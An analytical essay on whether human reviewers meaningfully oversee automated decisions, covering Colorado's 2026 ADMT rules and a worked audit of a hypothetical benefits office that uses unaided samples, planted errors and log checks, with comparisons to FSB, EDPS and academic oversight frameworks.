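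Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the October draft by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, who wanted records made at the time of the decision that show what a human decision-maker actually considered. Thornhill also asked for reasons specific to the decision. An applicant told only that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate. If the employer says it found four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record or dispute what counts as relevant.

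Records made at the time of a decision are harder to invent than explanations given after a complaint, though an officer can still tick a box without reviewing the case. An applicant who received specific reasons could point out that they overlook a letter in her file, which would be evidence that nobody had read it. Neither the office nor the attorney general can easily replace this check, because it relies on her knowledge of her own case.

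The law makes little use of that check. A company that decides it can rebut the presumption may conclude that its system is not covered and send no explanation, which leaves the applicant with no particular reason to suspect that the system mattered. She also cannot sue under this law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Companies must keep compliance records for three years, so an investigator could compare the written reasons with the logs. But the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work needed 0.4 of an extra full-time employee, or roughly 830 hours a year. If examining one company's claims about its reviewers took two working weeks, that employee could examine about ten companies a year. The department can assign other staff to the work, but it will probably accept most companies' files without checking them.

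### Summaries and drafts

The statute's definition of automated decision-making technology excludes any tool that a person uses "solely" for tasks such as summarising, translating, drafting or presenting information for people to review in administrative work. According to the August notice, because the law covers only the output of such technology, a summary or draft from an excluded tool cannot count as materially influencing a decision, however much it affects the reader.

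The word "solely" limits the exclusion. Suppose a language model summarises a benefit application and adds that the applicant "appears unreliable". The August draft defined an "inference" to include any opinion or characterisation, so the office could hardly claim that this tool only summarises. Now suppose the model lists the facts accurately and reports that a payslip is missing, but omits the employer's letter explaining why. This summary contains no opinion, yet it could easily determine the outcome.

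The same goes for drafts. A model that writes a refusal letter after an officer has decided only saves typing, but one that writes the letter first, for an officer who will sign it unless something looks wrong, has in effect made a recommendation. An attorney general could argue that the second tool does more than draft, but the office would reply that it produces only a letter, not a score, rank or recommendation. As officials and companies replace scores with language models that write text, tools of this kind may have more influence on decisions.

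The rules also exclude spreadsheets that require human analysis and do not use machine learning. A tool like Chinook, which Canada's immigration department describes as based on Excel, might well fall under both exclusions.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Without it, an employer who used software to translate a CV or sort applications by date might have to send every rejected candidate an explanation of the software's role. A narrower exclusion could have exempted these uses while leaving the rules to cover a summary that replaces the original. For example, it could have exempted a summarising tool only if the decision-maker also opened the documents it summarised. Most software already records whether a user has opened a document.

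### Objections from both sides

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the October presumption "conflates correlation with causation". The presumption applies even to a trained reviewer who reaches the same correct conclusion as the machine on independent grounds. Crenshaw thought that this would penalise accuracy and remove the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

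The point about causation is correct, and the matched office is an example. But a presumption only determines who must produce evidence, and the matched office could produce plenty. The presumption therefore seems to create the opposite incentive, because a company that really reviews its decisions can rebut it and avoid the law's duties. Crenshaw's objection is stronger where the evidence is expensive. If a lender decides 100,000 applications a year and spends five minutes documenting each review, the documentation alone would take more than 8,000 hours, or about four full-time employees.

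Crenshaw asked the department to strike the words "consistent with the outcome" and to make the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review the test. The adopted text appears to omit those words without adding the test Crenshaw proposed. The presumption no longer depends on agreement, so it covers more decisions than the version the Chamber complained about.

Crenshaw also argued that the draft rules on human review went too far, saying the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. But the statute also requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence and not default to the output. These are the two requirements that a rubber-stamping reviewer would fail.

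Lenders were more worried about fixed rules. The trade association AFSA (2026) supported Standard 2 but pointed out that in high-volume lending a documented cut-off, such as a recent bankruptcy, often settles an application without any human analysis. It wanted such cut-offs to count as rebuttal, as they did in Standard 1. The October draft recognised consistently applied hard cut-offs, as AFSA had asked, though others may have asked for the same thing. This concession is reasonable where the cut-off is independent of the AI. But if a company sets a minimum AI score, the AI's output still decides the result, and applying the minimum consistently increases its influence.

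At the hearing on 26 October, technology, banking and other business groups complained that the rules conflicted with existing laws and left too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The department had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw replied that this promise would not bind later enforcement decisions.

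Consumer groups, by contrast, urged stronger rules. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, which campaigns on children's use of technology, filed joint comments, and a lawyer from EPIC testified at the hearing. The adopted rules gave each side some of what it wanted. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they expressly cover the servicing of existing loans and debt collection, and set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

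### The rules in December 2026

In early December the rules had been adopted but were not yet final. After 1 January, if the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company will normally get notice and 60 days to do so. The attorney general can skip this step for companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provision for notice and time to fix violations expires in 2030.

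A lawsuit has also put enforcement on hold. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 law. The case continued after the legislature replaced that law. A court order bars Colorado from enforcing the new law until two weeks after the judge rules, according to Staney. No company has yet had to rebut the presumption, so nobody knows whether the attorney general would accept a ticked box as evidence of a review or would ask to see the logs.

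## An audit of where influence lies, worked through for one office

An auditor who relied on one method could easily misjudge an office. Override rates are identical in the unread, matched and penalised offices, review times don't show what a reader concluded, and a withholding trial doesn't reveal why officers follow a recommendation. The procedure below combines these published methods so that the auditor can check each result against the others. The combination is new, and nobody has tested it yet.

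1. Map every point where the AI filters, ranks, summarises or recommends, including points that no reviewer sees. For each one, record how many cases pass through it and who set its rules.
2. Ask who can change the options and what it costs to refuse a recommendation, using questions like those adapted from Arnstein's ladder.
3. Read the logs for overrides and review times, and compare the times with how long a file takes to read.
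4. Have officers decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendations.
5. Plant errors in the ordinary queue and count how many the officers catch.
6. Trace a few contested cases in full, from the application to the letter, as Dahl traced decisions in New Haven.
7. Compare the accounts of officers, managers and applicants with one another and with the records.

The map has to come first because it determines which cases the auditor samples, but she should not follow the rest of the list strictly in order. She needs the old logs before anyone knows what she is looking for. Planting should start before the unaided sample, because asking officers to decide 200 files without help would remind them that someone is checking.

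### The map and the cost of disagreeing

The hypothetical benefits office can serve as an example. All its figures are invented. The system recommends 2,000 refusals a year and officers reverse 40 of them. The auditor does not yet know whether the office is more like the unread, the matched or the penalised one. Her map looks like this:

| Point | What the system does | Cases a year | Who checks before it takes effect |
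|---|---|---|---|
| Online form | Warns some people that they may not qualify | Unknown | Nobody |
| Completeness filter | Closes applications | 3,000 | Nobody |
| Recommended grants | Starts payment | 6,000 | Nobody |
| Summary | Condenses the file | 2,000 | The officer, if she opens the file |
| Recommended refusals | Proposes refusing | 2,000 | The officer |
| Refusal letter | Drafts the reasons | 1,960 | The officer who signs it |

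Officers see 2,000 of the 11,000 applications. The office tells applicants that a person confirms every refusal, but the filter also closes applications that no officer sees, which leaves 3,000 people without a benefit. The rest of the audit covers the recommended refusals, so the auditor would have to reopen a sample of the closed applications and report on the filter separately.

The second step produces mixed evidence. Officers can confirm a refusal or change it to a grant, but only the head of policy can change the threshold that triggers a recommendation. Officers must also write the 24-minute justification each time they change a refusal. The appraisal rules do not mention overrides, so on paper disagreeing takes more of an officer's time but does not harm her career.

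### The logs, the sample and the planted errors

The auditor times experienced officers and finds that a typical file takes six minutes to read. According to the log, the median review lasts 40 seconds, and only 300 of the 2,000 reviews (15 percent) last at least six minutes. Reading every file would take 200 hours a year.

She then draws 200 of last year's 2,000 files at random, removes the recommendation and the result, and gives each file to an officer who has not seen it. Officers grant 24 of the 200 applications, or 12 percent, compared with 2 percent in normal work.

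effect of the recommendation = 12% − 2% = 10 percentage points, or about 200 refusals a year

At 12 percent, officers working alone would disagree with 240 of the 2,000 recommendations. If they override only where they would have disagreed, they act on 40 of those disagreements and give up the other 200:

switch rate = (240 − 40) ÷ 240 = 83%

The auditor can also roughly test that assumption, because she knows what the office originally did with each file. Suppose the office had reversed four of the 200 refusals, and officers working unaided grant three of those four. The fourth reversal then went to an applicant whom the second officer would have refused, and officers had given up 21 of their 24 disagreements, or 88 percent. There are too few cases to favor 88 percent over 83, but the assumption does not appear to be badly wrong.

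Over five months, the auditor also plants 50 incorrect refusal recommendations. Officers catch nine, or 18 percent (95 percent interval, about 10 to 31 percent).

### Which office it is

| | This office | Unread | Matched | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided grants in 200 files | 24 | Any number | About 4 | About 40 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 9 | 0 or 1 | Nearly all | Only the clearest |
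| Median review | 40 seconds | Seconds | Six minutes or more | Six minutes or more |
| Penalty for reversing | None found | None | None | A worse appraisal |

The results rule out the matched office, where officers and the system would almost always have agreed. They fit the unread office best, but not perfectly, because at least one officer is reading some of the files. If officers reversed planted errors as rarely as they reverse ordinary refusals, the chance of their catching nine or more out of 50 would be less than one in a million.

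Aghion and Tirole's model gives an estimate of how many. The unaided sample supplies the number that the override rate alone could not, which is how often an informed reviewer would disagree. Dividing the override rate by it gives E, the chance that she is informed:

E = 2% ÷ 12% = 0.17

Officers behave as if they read about one file in six and decide freely when they do. The auditor collected the log and the planted-error results separately, and they give similar figures of 15 and 18 percent.

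Officers who are penalised for overrides could produce the same override rate and catch as few planted errors, because fear would stop them from acting on what they read. The review times make that explanation unlikely here, and the auditor can test it further by comparing the planted errors that officers caught with those they missed. Suppose officers spent at least six minutes on ten of the 50 planted files before choosing a result, and caught eight of those ten errors but only one of the other 40. Officers who have read a file would then seem willing to reverse a refusal. But suspicion may also explain some of the longer reviews, because an officer who notices something odd in a summary will probably go on to read the file.

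The auditor traces eight of the 21 files that the office refused and an unaided officer granted. In seven, nobody had opened the file before confirming the refusal. In the eighth, the officer had read the file and noted that the applicant was "probably entitled", but her supervisor then told her to confirm the refusal and let the applicant appeal. One would expect such an instruction in the penalised office, but here it was given without any appraisal rule. One case cannot show how common such instructions are, but it gives the auditor a reason to talk to that supervisor's other staff.

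The accounts differ most when the auditor asks about particular files. Managers say officers read every file, and officers say in general terms that they "check" every refusal. When she asks officers about refusals they confirmed that morning, most describe the system's summary. Of 30 refused applicants she interviews, 12 say their refusal letter did not account for a document they had sent. In 9 of those cases, the document is in the file.

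The officers who decided the sample saw no recommendation and also read the files, so either difference could explain the 10-point effect. To find out which, the auditor could give officers another 200 files with the recommendation visible and six minutes set aside for each. If they grant about 12 percent, the office mainly needs to give them time to read. If they still grant 2 percent, more time will not help, and the auditor should look for automation bias or pressure from supervisors.

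Giving officers that time would require only about a sixth of a full-time job. Reading every file would take about 178 more hours a year, and writing 200 more justifications would take 80.

### What other results would have meant

If officers had granted only four of the 200 sampled applications, with everything else unchanged, the recommendations would have made almost no difference to the results. But officers would still have missed most of the planted errors. Applicants would get the decisions officers would have made, until a software update or new threshold changed the recommendations and nobody noticed.

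Suppose instead that officers had granted 24 as before, but taken eight minutes over each ordinary file and caught 45 of the 50 planted errors. They would then be reading the files and correcting clear mistakes, but following the system on questions of judgement, such as whether an applicant had a good reason for leaving a job. The auditor would need their confidential opinions after they had seen the recommendation to find out whether it had persuaded them.

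If officers spend a long time on reviews but catch few errors, they may be penalised for acting on the errors they find, or they may not know the rules well. Their confidential opinions would also help show which explanation is right. Officers who identify the errors privately need protection when they act on them, and those who can't identify them need training.

### How uncertain the 12 percent is

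With 24 grants in 200 files, the 95 percent interval for the grant rate is about 8 to 17 percent. The recommendation would then account for 120 to 300 refusals a year, and the switch rate would be between 76 and 88 percent.

This interval is too narrow if some officers are much more generous than others, because 20 files decided by one officer then contain less information than 20 files decided by 20 officers. Statisticians correct for this with a *design effect*:

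design effect = 1 + (files per officer − 1) × ρ

Here ρ measures how similar one officer's decisions are to each other, beyond what the files explain. If ten officers decide 20 files each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 200 files give about as much information as 103 independent ones. The interval widens to between 7 and 20 percent, or roughly 100 to 350 refusals a year.

To narrow the range to two points either way, the auditor would need to read more than 1,000 files even without a design effect, which would take at least 100 hours. She probably doesn't need that precision, because even 7 percent is more than three times the rate at which officers grant these applications in normal work.

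A larger sample would not remove bias. Officers may be more generous with closed files because no money depends on the answer, which would make 12 percent too high. The figure would be too low if years of working with the system have made officers as strict as the system is. The auditor can reduce the first problem by hiding the recommendation in live files, but then she won't have two decisions on the same file to compare.

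Twelve percent is also not an error rate, because the officers who decided the sampled applications may have been wrong. If a second officer, also unaided, grants 16 of the same 24 applications, then about a third of the disagreement depends on which officer reads the file. In any case, the office should reopen the 21 applications that it refused and an unaided officer granted, and the auditor should get its agreement to reopen such cases before she starts.

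### How published schemes compare

No published scheme considered here is designed to answer exactly this question. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework developed from a 2025 seminar of researchers in fields from computer science to law. Its standard for oversight is how much the oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, officers in the matched office achieve little even though they decide every file, because the system seldom gives them a reason to step in.

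The framework describes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. People can take over when the system fails, they can detect its errors, or they and the system together can do better than either alone. The audit tests the second by planting errors. Testing the third would require an independent standard for who should get the benefit, which the audit does not provide.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from compliance oversight and from systemic oversight, in which people watch results over weeks and retrain or redesign the system. This distinction is useful for the map because steps 3 to 5 would miss someone who reads the appeal statistics and persuades the head of policy to change the threshold. That person may have more influence than a colleague who reverses 40 refusals a year.

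The closest match to this audit is *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a survey by the EU's data protection supervisor that does not represent the supervisor's policy position. It recommends feedback channels for the people affected, and regular external audits of how far operators depend on a system and whether they should judge a case before seeing its output. It calls for standard measures but does not provide them. This audit's unaided sample and planted errors could be candidates.

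The survey warns that sampling can miss groups for whom a system works badly, and suggests checking more cases where the risk is high or the system is unsure. An auditor who does this has to weight the results. Suppose the system is unsure about 400 of the 2,000 refusals, and officers would grant 36 percent of those and 6 percent of the rest. They would then grant 240, or 12 percent of all the refusals. If she samples 100 files from each group, officers will grant about 42 of the 200, an unweighted rate of 21 percent.

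An audit result should also expire when the system or its settings change. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard statement of what an AI agent may do, how independently, where, and under which controls. It lists changes that would invalidate the statement, such as a new model or wider access. The benefits office's 12 percent figure should likewise expire when the supplier updates the system or the head of policy moves the threshold.

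Under the same scheme, a claim that a person approves an agent's actions fails if the approval logs show "reflexive acceptance". This is a good test as long as the assessor looks beyond the share of actions approved, which is as high in the matched office as in the unread one.

All these tests could miss what happens to an officer's objection after she makes it. The ledger proposed in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* would record this and attach to each change a test that people can rerun on later versions. For example, an officer complains that the system refuses people whose documents arrive late, the developers change a setting, and the office keeps 20 such files as a test. If an update makes the system refuse them again, the office finds out before any applicants do. The paper also proposes vouchers that let authorised people pause a particular function, which would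 give officers some control over the system as well as over single files.

The ledger comes from a study of documents from four urban planning projects. Their records of participation were mostly narrative and seldom followed a system from one version to the next. There is no evidence yet that institutions would keep the ledger up to date. It would also miss an objection that an officer never raised because she expected nobody to listen.

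### Gaming and the office's own logs

Once managers know what an auditor measures, they can try to produce the right numbers. Suppose they learn that officers working alone would grant 12 percent, and order them to reverse 12 percent of refusals. The officers pick 240 refusals at random and reverse them. The grant rates with and without the recommendation are now equal, so the recommendation appears to have no effect and the calculated switch rate falls to zero.

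However, only about 29 of the 240 random reversals would fall on files where the officers would have disagreed, so the officers would still be giving up 211 of their 240 disagreements, or 88 percent. The auditor would discover this by comparing decisions file by file and by checking the planted errors, because officers who reverse files at random catch only about 12 percent of those errors.

Using several measures together therefore makes gaming harder, though not impossible. Managers might tell officers which files are planted, or assign the best officers to the unaided sample. The EU survey describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust into oversight, partly by rotating auditors and publishing test results. Rotation seems particularly useful, since an auditor who returns every year will tend to reuse her methods and may come to depend on the office's goodwill.

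A harder problem is that the auditor depends on the office's logs for the review times, the override rate, and the list from which she draws her sample. She can't sample refusals that are missing from the logs. Hsu and colleagues make a similar complaint about finance, where outsiders who rely on an agent depend on the institution's description of it. Their scheme distinguishes between claims an institution asserts on the basis of its own evidence, claims it has tested in its own environment, and claims an independent assessor has verified with the same tests.

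The 50 planted files can help the auditor check the log, because she knows when each one entered the queue and what it contained. If three are missing, or if reviews she timed at 30 seconds appear as six minutes, she should not trust the rest of the log. She can also find refused applicants through advice centres and look for their cases in the log, or compare the number of refusals it records with the number of letters the office posted.

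These checks work only if the office gives her access. If it refuses, an outsider with no legal right of access could still interview applicants and submit test applications, but she could not measure a switch rate. If the office refused to allow the unaided sample, that would not prove that officers rubber-stamp, but the office would lack the best evidence for its claim that they decide.

### Whether to rely on reviewers at all

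In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and official guidelines. One of them, a Washington State law, allows agencies to use facial recognition for important decisions if those decisions get "meaningful human review". Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably provide the protection such policies promise, and that the policies make matters worse by giving governments an excuse to adopt faulty systems and letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame to junior staff.

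Green would require an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the system. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would fail however carefully people reviewed its output.

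The evidence from the benefits office supports much of this argument. The office's safeguard stops fewer than one in five planted errors, and an audit that led to modest improvements could make a bad system look respectable. If officers caught 30 of the 50 planted errors after a year of training, the office might advertise the progress while the filter kept closing 3,000 applications.

The claim that "people cannot do it" is too general to settle the question for a particular office. Call workers in Allegheny County and judges in Dane County stayed fairly independent of their tools, and the office can measure whether its benefits officers could do the same with six minutes per file. Green's first stage also requires this kind of measurement. An agency could run the unaided sample and the planted errors in a pilot on closed files, and publish the results with its justification.

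Green's proposal to require public approval before an office adopts a system is better timed than an ordinary audit. After three years, an office may have cut staff and built its budget around 40-second reviews, and it will be reluctant to withdraw the system whatever the auditor finds. But the public would base its approval on a pilot in which officers had enough time and knew that people were watching, so someone would still have to check later whether officers read the files during routine work.

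### Accountability for the whole process

Financial firms and their regulators have raised a different doubt, about whether people can approve AI actions one by one when there are so many. At roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers said that AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop, and several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes (Bank of England, 2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report a similar worry that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained". In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives of the Bank and of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered overall accountability more important.

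The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft published in June, still lists approval of individual cases as one of six common forms of oversight. Others include stepping in only when needed, setting overall limits on the system, and letting customers appeal. The draft suggests case-by-case approval where accuracy matters more than speed, and gives health insurance claims as an example. Cigna's 1.2-second reviews of such claims show that requiring case-by-case approval does little by itself to ensure that a person makes the decision.

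Under the draft, firms should also track overrides and investigate staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes. The draft describes oversight as meaningful only if people have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene. Many legal tests leave out incentive, which is what the penalised office lacks. The FSB's final guidance, issued in October, puts more emphasis on human approval. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), it recommends more intensive oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also drops the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees".

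Emphasising accountability for the whole process makes sense where nobody could review each case, such as when a bank's software blocks card payments within milliseconds. It also directs attention to the people who set thresholds and buy systems, who often have more influence than the reviewer. However, a director could accept full responsibility for 1,960 refusals that nobody read, so this approach determines who answers for a decision without establishing who made it.

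A director who is accountable for the whole process therefore needs the audit's figures at least as much as the officers do. Given the figures for this office, the director would have two defensible options. One is to pay for the extra 258 hours a year that officers need to read the files. The other is to drop the approval step, tell applicants that the system decides, and have officers review the cases of people who object. Under the second option, officers would review only the cases of applicants who object, so they would still need to decide a random sample unaided each year.
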